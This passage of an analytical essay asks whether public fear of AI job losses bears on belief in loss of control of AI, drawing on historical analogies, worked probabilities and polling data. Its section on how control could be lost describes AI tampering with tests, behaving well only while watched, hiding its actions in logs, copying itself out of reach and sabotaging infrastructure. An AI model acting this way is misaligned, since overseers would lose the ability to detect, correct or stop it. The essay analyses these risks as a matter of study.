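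ThePrint also reports that about 80 per cent of people in the four countries were already concerned about climate change and about 75 per cent knew of its effects on health. So the messages may have worked by reminding people of a connection they accepted, or by making it matter more to them. Carbon News says greater awareness of health impacts increased support for policies such as renewable energy and electric cars, which is again a finding about policy.

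*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of what a short message can usually achieve. It tested ten well-known approaches on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. The effects might be even smaller outside an experiment, where people also hear from those who deny that climate change is happening.

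### Supporting a policy without believing in the danger

Bain, Milfont and colleagues (2015) found that people can support action against a danger they don't believe in. For *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, they surveyed 6,196 people, mostly students, in 24 countries. They asked people what their society would be like if it acted on climate change, then how willing they were to act themselves, for example by saving energy or voting for green politicians. People who expected economic and scientific progress, or a more caring community, were more willing to act. Among those who accepted that climate change was real, these expectations predicted willingness about as well as how important they thought the issue was.

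The pattern was similar among the 908 people in 14 of the countries who were not convinced that climate change was real. They had reasons to act that did not depend on believing in it. But the benefits closest to a harm people can feel, less pollution and less disease, were the most weakly linked to willingness to act. Bain and colleagues measured correlations, so public-spirited people may have both expected good results and wanted to help, without one causing the other.

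Messages can also change what people believe about climate change. In an experiment with more than 10,000 people in India, the United Kingdom and the United States, researchers told some of them how much more likely climate change had made the heatwaves or floods of 2023. The share who believed that climate change had made extreme weather more likely rose by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. But those messages stated the causal link outright, and the harm people felt was a result of warming. 3* rules out a rise in belief in warming that comes only from fear of soot, and none of these experiments isolates that effect.

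### How closely AI resembles the two cases

In both older cases, people could relieve the felt harm and leave the larger danger in place. The same could happen with AI.

| Pair | Source of both harms | Felt harm | Catastrophic harm | A remedy for the felt harm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout and nuclear war | Nuclear weapons | Strontium-90 in bones | Blast, fire and cold | Testing underground |
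| Air pollution and warming | Burning fuel | Particles in lungs | Heat trapped by carbon dioxide | Filters on chimneys |
| Job loss and loss of control | More capable, autonomous AI | Lost pay | AI that people can't correct or stop | Income support |

The test ban is an encouraging precedent for building a coalition around job loss. Fear of fallout brought parents, dentists and schools into a debate that generals and physicists had dominated, and the treaty came six years after SANE's launch. Translators and bookkeepers who fear for their pay could likewise support AI regulation, even if they think loss of control is science fiction. But many of them might leave the coalition once the government had protected their incomes, even as companies went on building more autonomous systems.

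Whether action against a personal harm also reduces the larger danger depends partly on the remedy. A ban on all nuclear tests would have ended the fallout and made it harder to develop new weapons. Closing a coal-fired power station reduces both soot and carbon dioxide, whereas a filter removes only the soot. A law that limited how much work companies could hand over to AI without human supervision might protect some jobs and give AI systems fewer opportunities to escape control. Income support would help people who lost their jobs but would not reduce those opportunities.

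Job loss and loss of control of AI differ from fallout and nuclear war because many people doubt that AI could escape control, while hardly anyone in 1959 doubted that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. Fallout also threatened nearly every family whose children drank milk, while AI will probably take some people's jobs and make others richer, which could divide a coalition.

Air pollution and warming are closer to job loss and loss of control of AI because the mechanisms behind the two harms are easier to separate. But the public had heard about warming for decades before most of the experiments, and many people had already taken sides. Loss of control of AI is less familiar, so a message about it might change more minds, or people might dismiss it as too strange.

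People under pressure may also have little energy for a larger cause. *When Does Self-Interest Motivate Political Engagement* argues that presenting climate change as a threat to people's own health can raise their concern but discourage them from political action, partly because it can change how they see their own resources. According to Boyer, student radicals who went to organise in poor American neighbourhoods in 1963 and 1964 found that residents cared much less about the nuclear arms race than about rubbish collection. Someone who has just lost a job to AI may care more about next month's rent than about whether people could shut down a future AI system.

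## How AI would take jobs and how it would escape control

According to Premise 4, job loss and loss of control of AI are harms with different mechanisms, much as soot and warming are. We can check this by tracing the steps that lead to each harm from the beginning and seeing how many they share.

### How a job disappears

A company will replace a worker with AI if the AI can do the work, costs less than the worker and does what the company wants reliably enough that nobody has to redo it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and economic power, Drago and Laine (2025) imagine a system released in 2030 that does every task 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better than a company's junior employees. It does one junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. After a year's trial, the chief executive finds that keeping people involved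 slows the system down and makes the results worse.

Drago and Laine expect most firms to begin by hiring fewer juniors rather than firing everyone at once, because this saves money without the bad publicity of layoffs. A recession or a poor quarter might then lead a firm to dismiss its remaining juniors. As the systems improved, they would replace middle management and then senior management, until only the top executives were left. Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement", because AI replaces staff from the wide bottom of the organisation chart upwards. They admit that the last stage, a company with no human staff, is their most speculative. Regulation, unions, sceptical managers and clients who value personal contact could slow the process.

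A translator who loses her job to AI may find another. For mass unemployment to follow, AI would also have to do the new jobs almost as soon as they appeared, or do them so cheaply that nobody could live on the wages. Drago and Laine quote the researcher Matthew Barnett's guess of about a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence level before 2045.

At each stage, somebody keeps the AI because it does what they asked. A firm whose system lost invoices or ignored instructions would go back to human bookkeepers. The AI that replaces workers therefore tends to be obedient, at least in ways an employer can see.

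### How control could be lost

Active loss of control starts with a failure in training. If developers reward a system whenever its code passes a set of tests, it may learn to tamper with the tests instead of writing good code.

While the system is weak, its developers can usually catch the problem and retrain it. The danger grows once a system can recognise that it is being tested, behave well until the test is over, and then use whatever accounts, computers or money people have given it. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, notes that current systems sometimes edit their own logs to hide what they have done, without being asked. But people can still shut those systems down. They would lose control permanently only if they noticed the problem too late, found that the system had copied itself to computers they couldn't reach, or depended on it so heavily that they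 dared not switch it off.

AI would not have to be cheap or common to escape control. One expensive system in a laboratory might be enough, whereas replacing the world's bookkeepers would take many cheap copies.

| Condition | Mass job displacement | Active loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Needed | Needed |
| Ability to work for long periods without supervision | Needed to replace whole jobs | Needed |
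| Low running cost | Needed | Not needed |
| Use by many employers | Needed | Not needed, though it adds opportunities |
| Doing what the employer wants | Needed | Not needed, though the AI may have to seem obedient |
| Unintended aims | Not needed | Needed |
| People unable to correct or stop it | Not needed | Needed |

### Two test cases

Suppose AI systems do every job, including growing food, teaching children and auditing accounts, and always obey people, even when told to stop. The government taxes the profits and pays everyone an income. Job displacement would be complete, but there would be no loss of control, because people could still correct any system that acted against their interests.

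People could lose control of AI even if it took nobody's job. Suppose that the law forbids companies to replace staff with AI, and unemployment is 4 per cent. A laboratory trains a single system for its own research. The system has aims that its developers did not intend, copies itself to outside computers and disables the electricity grid when people try to remove the copies.

Both stories are coherent, so each harm can occur without the other, and premise 4 passes the test. But the test only shows what is possible, and harms that can occur separately may still have a common cause.

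The story about obedient AI also leaves out whom the AI obeys. If only a few shareholders can stop the systems, most people have lost a great deal of control, even though every system obeys its owners.

### What the two paths share

Job displacement and loss of control both require generally capable AI, since a system that can plan a product launch has many of the skills needed to plan a way around a security check. Both also require autonomy. An AI bookkeeper saves little money if a person must approve every entry, and an AI system has few chances to escape if people approve each step it takes.

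Competition between companies speeds up both job loss and loss of control of AI. A freight firm might use AI to set prices and book lorries, and employ 20 people to approve its decisions. If customers prefer a rival that answers in seconds because nobody checks its AI, the firm has to dismiss its checkers or lose the business. Dismissing them would put 20 people out of work and leave the AI unsupervised. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that such pressure would lead organisations to cede decisions to AI even where the people running them would rather not.

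Even so, job loss and active loss of control share only the steps that come before the damage, whereas skin cancer and ozone collapse share the step that does the damage, UV-B striking living cells. A laid-off bookkeeper has felt the effects of capable AI working as its owner intended, but she has learned little about what it would be like if it didn't.

### How much job losses should change belief

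Some invented numbers show how far a common cause could make job losses evidence of loss of control. Let C mean that AI becomes highly capable and autonomous, J that there is mass job loss, and L that people lose control of AI. Suppose that:

- p(C) = 0.3
- p(J | C) = 0.8 and p(J | not C) = 0.1
- p(L | C) = 0.1 and p(L | not C) = 0.005

Suppose also that once we know whether C is true, J and L are independent. Before any news about jobs, the chance of losing control is:

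p(L) = 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.005 = 3.35%

Then mass job loss arrives. It is much more likely if AI has become highly capable, so the probability of C rises:

p(C | J) = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 77%

p(L | J) ≈ 0.774 × 0.1 + 0.226 × 0.005 ≈ 7.9%

The chance of losing control has more than doubled, although in this example job loss does not cause it. If mass job loss does not happen, the chance falls to about 1.3 per cent.

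For someone who already knows that C is true, the chance of losing control should stay at 10 per cent whether or not anyone is out of work. So layoffs should change the minds of people who don't follow AI more than those of people who build it.

The assumption of independence may be wrong, because companies probably wouldn't give most of their work to systems they couldn't trust. If mass job loss is a sign that AI is obedient, p(L | C and J) might be only 4 per cent. The risk when capable AI doesn't cause mass job loss would then have to be 34 per cent to keep the overall risk from capable AI at 10 per cent. It might be that high because employers had tried the systems and found them untrustworthy. With these numbers, news of mass job loss slightly lowers the chance of losing control, to about 3.2 per cent.

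The error could also be in the opposite direction. If replacing workers itself makes AI harder to control, the risk from capable AI might be 12 per cent with mass job loss and 2 per cent without it.

| Assumption about highly capable AI | Risk with mass job loss | Risk without mass job loss | Overall risk after news of mass job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss makes no difference | 10% | 10% | 7.9% |
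| Job loss is a sign of obedient AI | 4% | 34% | 3.2% |
| Replacing workers weakens control | 12% | 2% | 9.4% |

In each row, the overall risk before the news is 3.35 per cent. The news raises it as long as the risk from capable AI that has caused mass job loss is above about 4.2 per cent.

For active loss of control, the truth probably lies between the top two rows. An employer can see whether an AI system files invoices correctly, but not whether it would behave the same way if nobody could stop it. Wide adoption is therefore good evidence that AI is obedient at work, but much weaker evidence that it has the aims its developers intended. Job losses should raise a reasonable person's estimate of the risk, though by less than the top row suggests. The bottom row applies only if job loss helps to cause loss of control, as several writers have argued.

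### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well now but aren't guaranteed to keep doing so. People influence these systems deliberately, such as by voting or refusing to buy something, and also because the systems can't run without human work and thought. A government that depends on workers' taxes, and needs clerks and soldiers to carry out its orders, must keep many people willing to cooperate. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

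If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more aggressively than people did. Trouble in one system also spreads to others, because wealth buys political influence, which can be used to gain more wealth. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the drift could leave humanity permanently unable to command resources or affect events, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

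This process could happen even if no AI were misaligned in the strict sense and every system did what its owner intended. In a town where AI has taken nearly all the work, the bank's AI might lend elsewhere because the returns are better, the transport ministry's AI might cut bus routes that bring in no revenue, and the local paper's AI might write whatever keeps readers scrolling. Each owner would be satisfied, but the town would lose its credit, its bus and the reporter who would have investigated these changes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as an unintended result of many AI systems, with no single deciding event. In the route it describes, AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't afford to meet their basic needs.

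Premise 4 therefore fails for passive loss of control, and someone who fears job displacement already fears part of the catastrophe.

One objection is that institutions can restrain one another. If AI companies grow too powerful, voters can elect a government that taxes and regulates them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the restraining institution may be losing its own connection to people at the same time. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its advice from their products would find it hard to restrain them. Checks could therefore fail together, but the reply doesn't show that they would. Governments have restrained powerful industries before, and because the process is gradual by definition, voters would have years of warning.

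People can also depend on something without being powerless. City dwellers depend completely on water engineers but are not ruled by them, because the city can dismiss bad engineers and hire others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It allows that people might stay numerous and prosperous while losing their say over civilisation's direction, but it calls their disempowerment permanent only if they have also lost every realistic means of restoring that say. By this standard, much of the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe could be reversed, and it matters a great deal when that stops being possible.

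Nobody can yet say when that is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Kulveit and colleagues list finding such tipping points as a research priority. It adds that, even for military AI alone, the idea still needs a formal framework to define it, and that human control might shrink too subtly for anyone to notice in time. This makes the danger hard to guard against, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because sceptics who point out that society still seems to be in charge can always be told that the decline is too subtle to see.

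*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stopped after AI had replaced illustrators and bookkeepers but before it could replace electricians and soldiers, governments would still need millions of people. Progress has shown little sign of stopping so far, but a law or a war could interrupt it even if no technical obstacle did.

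People could also lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, argues that workers will face competition from teams of people and AI before they face it from autonomous AI. Such a team may win because it is faster, even if its human members let the AI's output override their own values. A newspaper could keep all its editors and still print mostly what its software suggested. This makes gradual disempowerment more plausible but weakens its connection with job loss, because employment would not fall as the editors lost influence.

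Replacing workers could also make active loss of control more likely. According to *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), companies that substitute AI for staff often save money immediately but erode the human skills that keep complex systems governable. In software, people still need to check and maintain AI's output, and they learn to do so in junior jobs. If firms stop hiring juniors, as Drago and Laine expect, experienced checkers will become scarce some years later, when today's seniors retire. Fewer people would then be able to notice what was wrong with a misaligned system. The size of this effect is uncertain, since firms could train specialists to check AI without first employing them to do the work, but it is still a reason to take the bottom row of the table seriously.

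### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue more narrowly that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, as taxpayers and employees, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power, for example by voting or rebelling. A state builds schools because educated citizens produce more for it to tax, and that return would disappear once AI did the work.

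Drago and Laine call the result the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue on average in the OECD's mostly rich member states in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. If governments came to depend on taxes from AI companies as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, that would show the intelligence curse had begun.

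For broader evidence, they cite research by McInnes and colleagues on how technology changed who held power in the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron made it possible to arm whole armies, and power and wealth spread more widely. This supports the idea that rulers treat people better when they need more of them, though many other things also changed between the Bronze and Iron Ages.

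Norway is the standard counterexample. It draws about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and has put the proceeds into a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine answer that Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and that few countries could copy it. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. But if, as they imply, strong institutions can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need, job loss alone does not bring on the curse, and the countries that lead in AI will not all be as vulnerable as Congo.

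Oman is a harder case for Drago and Laine, because it was never a democracy. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare it with Equatorial Guinea. Autocrats have ruled both countries since the 1970s, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a state with AI surveillance and armed drones would have much less to fear.

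*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, makes a cruder version of the argument. It describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's fall in child mortality, one of the fastest in the world. This exaggeration doesn't affect the paper's practical advice, which is that governments should pass the tax before mass unemployment, while they still have a reason to care what voters want.

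Some people expect certain jobs to survive because customers will insist on a human. Most parents, for example, would rather leave their children with a human teacher than with a machine. Drago and Laine accept this but argue that someone must also pay the teacher, and that neither the state nor jobless parents would have the money or the motive. Their argument is stronger for private schools than for public ones, since jobless parents could still vote for a government that funded schools.

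Other critics expect AI to make everyone so rich that power hardly matters, or to help people cooperate well enough to escape competitive pressure. Drago and Laine grant that abundance would reduce the harm, but doubt that people with no power could count on keeping their share. They also hope for better tools for cooperation, but expect AI to replace workers before those tools are ready.

A stronger objection is that people without jobs can still have influence. In many democracies, retired people do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Drago and Laine could reply that working people pay for those pensions, and support them because they expect to grow old themselves. No country has tried to keep up such a system when hardly anyone worked.

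The intelligence curse could happen without misaligned AI, and people would keep control of AI for most of the scenario. Drago and Laine expect people to go on directing the powerful organisations, "at least for a while". Most of humanity would lose its influence to the people who owned AI that obeyed them. In the worst case they describe, a long pursuit of AI power at the expense of human welfare ends in extinction, but a reader could accept everything they say about incentives and still think that AI would never escape its owners' control. Fear of losing a job could make the curse very believable without making misaligned AI any more believable.

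### When AI replaces AI researchers

Automating one kind of work, building and testing AI systems, bears directly on misaligned AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than itself, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces today's idea of recursive self-improvement to this argument. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance.

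Automating AI research could lead to loss of control. AI systems would first run the experiments and then choose them, and progress would speed up. The remaining staff would have less time to test each model before the next one arrived, and would understand less about how it was made. If testers miss a model's unintended aims, that model may help design its successors and could pass those aims on to models that are even harder to test. Piper writes that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic both intend AI to do most of this research soon, with people eventually reduced to reading results and reports. According to Scribner, an OpenAI employee described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with AI running experiments that people direct.

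*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the best evidence on the speed of AI development, which comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. If the contributions add up, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level.

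That estimate has a wide range, with different ways of analysing the benchmarks giving accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. At the bottom of the range, AI would account for a gain of only 8 per cent. Much of the evidence also concerned tasks with clear answers, unlike choosing a promising research direction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

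Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, and thinks full self-improvement may be less than a year away. Salvaggio is more sceptical, noting that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Such a company benefits from seeming close to a breakthrough. But METR's estimate drew on internal data as well as the company's public claims, and even the figure of 1.4 would be a substantial change within about a year. It is reasonable to conclude that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but much less certain that the process will soon run without people.

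Faster research is not necessarily dangerous, as Scribner also points out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, though it found that those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If every model had the aims its developers intended, automated research would produce more capable models that were still obedient, and perhaps better ways of checking them. So this route to catastrophe requires misaligned AI, unlike gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse.

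Automated research also affects jobs in general, because it would speed the arrival of the capable AI on which both mass job loss and loss of control depend. In the worked example, it would raise the probability of C. But an accountant who fears for her job has no particular reason to think about who tests new models in San Francisco. The researchers whose work matters most are a tiny part of any country's workforce, so replacing them would barely change the unemployment figures. They may not even lose their jobs, since a laboratory could hand its research to AI and keep all its staff on higher salaries to read the AI's reports, though they would no longer have time to check them.

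## Whether people who fear for their jobs also fear loss of control

If fear of job loss makes loss of control more believable, people who fear for their jobs should believe in loss of control more often than people who don't. Pollsters could check this with surveys, but they usually publish the answers about jobs and about loss of control separately. Researchers who have compared fears in the same people have mostly measured something other than belief in loss of control.

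### Early studies of the same people

The most striking gap comes from Saudi Arabia, where Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people through social media in the second half of 2023 for *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*. People who strongly agreed that they feared AI might soon replace them at work scored an average of 9.35 on a 13-point scale of existential anxiety, compared with 5.85 for those who strongly disagreed.

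The scale has little to do with loss of control. Psychologists wrote it long before ChatGPT, and it contains statements such as "I know life has meaning". Alkhalifah and colleagues only added a phrase asking people to answer with recent AI developments in mind. Nearly half of the respondents had not heard of such developments, yet they scored 8.62, almost the same as people who had tried a chatbot (8.65). They were probably reporting how anxious they felt in general.

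The details also fit fear of unemployment better than fear of extinction. Of the people most afraid of replacement, 88 per cent reported feelings of emptiness, against 50 per cent of the least afraid. Anxiety about death was very common in both groups. The large gap depends on the 26 people who strongly disagreed. The averages for everyone else ranged only from 8.44 to 9.39.

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) came closer to this question in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. In October 2023 they asked 396 American voters and 118 AI experts how likely and how damaging 18 AI risks would be over the next decade or two. They grouped risks into a cluster when people's ratings of them correlated above 0.5. AI taking over from governments, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction formed one cluster for both voters and experts. Job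 losses came under economic disruption, and voters' likelihood estimates for socio-economic risks clustered with those for monopolies.

One economic risk, a global financial meltdown, did cluster with catastrophe in the voters' estimates. The survey's example of a meltdown was a stock market crash caused by automated trading systems with too much power and too little oversight. That resembles loss of control, so the link with catastrophe is what we would expect if 3* is true. But a meltdown is a bigger disaster than a wave of layoffs, and people may group risks by size. The cut-off also hides weaker links, since a correlation of 0.45 between job losses and extinction would have left them in separate clusters.

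Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that many worries about AI go together. In May 2024 they asked 1,330 American adults about eight of them, including AI threatening a job they had trained for, robots becoming conscious, and robots that look like kittens teaching children to read. The answers formed a single scale with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of questions. For k questions with similar variation and an average correlation of r between them:

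alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With eight questions, an alpha of 0.87 implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between pairs of questions. So people who worried more than most about one use of AI, such as phone scams, tended to worry more than most about others, such as robot teachers, even though the two have little in common besides AI. This looks more like a general feeling about AI than a judgment about how each harm would happen. But the average doesn't give the correlation for any particular pair, and fear of conscious robots isn't necessarily fear of losing control, since a conscious robot could still be obedient.

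All three studies are now dated, because they use answers collected between July 2023 and May 2024, when few people had seen an AI system carry out a long task by itself.

### Newer polls of job fear

Polls from 2026 link fear of job loss to other opinions about AI, but not to fear of losing control of it. YouGov (2026) reported in May that 74 per cent of Americans who were very worried about AI replacing jobs their families depend on were pessimistic about its long-term effects on society, compared with 35 per cent of those who were not worried at all. But job loss is one of AI's possible long-term effects, so the two questions partly measure the same opinion. In a March survey of 2,500 adults, CBS News (2026) found that people who expected AI to reduce jobs were more likely to want the government to restrict it, but they might want that only to protect jobs.

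Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center were better placed to study the two fears together, because they interviewed most of their respondents twice in 2026. In the spring, 29 per cent of adults were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another 30 per cent were not working, so the figure among people with jobs was about 41 per cent. But the researchers did not repeat the job question in the summer, and they did not ask about extinction or loss of control. Their published tables break down the answers by party, age and use of AI, so readers cannot cross-tabulate the two fears.

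Older people show that concern about AI doesn't require fear for one's own job. In the Annenberg survey, only 8 per cent of people aged 65 and over were worried about their own jobs or hours, mainly because most of them had stopped working. Yet *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, found that 59 per cent of this age group were more concerned than excited about AI, the highest share of any age group. Some of them may fear for their grandchildren's jobs.

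A questionnaire for academics in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) has people rate, from 1 to 10, how far they agree that AI "will destroy humankind" and that it "will cause many job losses". A national pollster could easily add these two statements to any survey and publish the cross-tabulation. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) points out that national averages can hide groups who combine their worries about AI differently, so a single correlation could mislead. For example, illustrators who fear for their income but dismiss rogue AI as hype could cancel out programmers who fear both.

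### How the two fears have changed

The two fears seemed to move in opposite directions. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37 per cent in March 2025 to 43 per cent in June. Over a longer period, from August 2024 to June 2025, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48 to 31 per cent. The June poll alone had a margin of error of about 4 points, so some of the rise in concern about extinction could be due to chance.

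If people feared extinction mainly because they expected job cuts, that fear should have fallen when they began to expect fewer cuts. But workers' worry about losing their own jobs or hours hardly changed, at 35 per cent in both July 2023 and June 2025. A worker can expect fewer cuts across an industry and still be just as afraid of losing their own job.

Expectations of job loss then rose. McClain and Park report that 71 per cent of American adults in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Gallup (2026) found an increase from 73 to 79 per cent in a year, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) put the figure at 70 per cent in March. These figures are about the country's jobs, and people's expectations about their own jobs can differ. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans expected AI to destroy jobs, but workers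 did not expect to lose their own.

Overall concern about AI barely changed while these expectations rose. In the Pew surveys, 51 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited in 2024 and 52 per cent in 2026. But concern changed a lot within some age groups.

| Age group | Change in share expecting fewer jobs, 2024 to 2026 | Change in share more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 points | +16 points |
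| 30–49 | +8 points | +4 points |
| 65 and over | +5 points | No change |
| 50–64 | +3 points | −9 points |

The more an age group came to expect job losses, the more its concern about AI grew. This is the best sign in recent polling that expectations about jobs and general feelings about AI change together. But there are only four age groups, and something else, such as difficulty finding a first job, may have changed both answers among the young. Being more concerned than excited about AI is also very different from believing that people could lose control of it.

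It is harder to find a trend in beliefs about catastrophe, because pollsters have worded the question so differently.

| Poll | What people were asked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, June 2025 | Whether AI ending the human race concerned them | 43% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether human extinction because of AI was likely | 27% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | Whether everyone would die if anybody built superintelligence | 22% |
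| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Whether it concerned them that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The jump from 43 to 73 per cent in 15 months doesn't mean that fear of catastrophe nearly doubled, because the polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether future systems could "potentially threaten" survival, a much weaker claim than ending the human race. Its pollsters also called people shortly after prominent warnings about rogue AI agents. YouGov (2026) tested a much stronger statement by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that makes no allowance for luck or good engineering, and half of respondents disagreed with it. The two lower figures measure belief, while the two higher ones measure worry, a difference that Trippenbach and colleagues also described in earlier polls.

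Fear of extinction also isn't necessarily fear of loss of control, since people might expect a government or a terrorist to end humanity by misusing AI. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous agents harming it. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same month, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

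Poll wording also affects whether the two fears seem to compete. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that voters lean towards economic disruption when asked whether that or AI falling out of human control worries them more. Someone who fears both can name only one. When the Associated Press and NORC had people rate government aims separately, about 8 in 10 called it very or extremely important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

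Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which reports that poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver. His main concern is losing his job, and he can picture self-driving lorries on the motorway day and night. He also brings up *The Terminator*, in which robots kill people. Theusch has both dangers in mind, but he seems to have got the idea of killer robots from the film rather than from the prospect of unemployment.

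### Believing in extinction and ranking AI first

Belief in an AI catastrophe has had little effect on how voters rank AI as an issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Of those polled, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

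By these figures, about 2 per cent of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. So about 7 per cent of voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI that highly, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else. Rounding makes both numbers rough, but the difference is small. Most of the voters who prioritised AI did not think it would probably end humanity. They must have had another reason, and worry about jobs is an obvious candidate.

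The headline is too harsh, because a voter who puts rent and healthcare first may still care about extinction. Jain and a colleague argue that the danger stays theoretical to people until they see AI's effects in their own lives. As evidence, they note that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except in software engineering and manufacturing, where exposure to AI is already greatest. This supports the idea that experiencing a harm can change what people want from government, but it doesn't show a change in their beliefs about extinction, which many of these voters already thought likely.

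### Other reasons for the two fears to go together

If a poll did find that people who fear for their jobs are more likely to believe in loss of control, general distrust could explain it. Someone who distrusts AI companies has a reason to expect layoffs and a separate reason to doubt that the companies' systems are safe. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that 78 per cent of Americans thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who said the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37 to 47 per cent in less than a year.

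An invented example shows how large a gap distrust could produce. In it, half of the public distrusts AI companies. Of this half, 60 per cent fear for their jobs and 50 per cent believe in loss of control. In the trusting half, the figures are 20 and 10 per cent. Within each half, people who fear for their jobs are no more likely than the rest to believe in loss of control. But a pollster who ignored trust would find that 40 per cent of those who fear for their jobs believe in loss of control, against 23 per cent of those who don't.

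A belief that AI will soon become highly capable could cause both fears, because both harms depend on such AI. Fear of losing control of AI could also lead to fear of job loss, as when someone reads a book about superintelligence and then starts to fear for her job.

News coverage can increase a fear even when the danger hasn't changed. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) found that concern about AI taking jobs in Latin America peaked in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. It attributes the peak to changes in how pollsters framed the question and to heavier media attention. A newspaper that runs a story about layoffs beside one about an AI agent that didn't follow instructions could make its readers more afraid of both, even if none of them linked the two.

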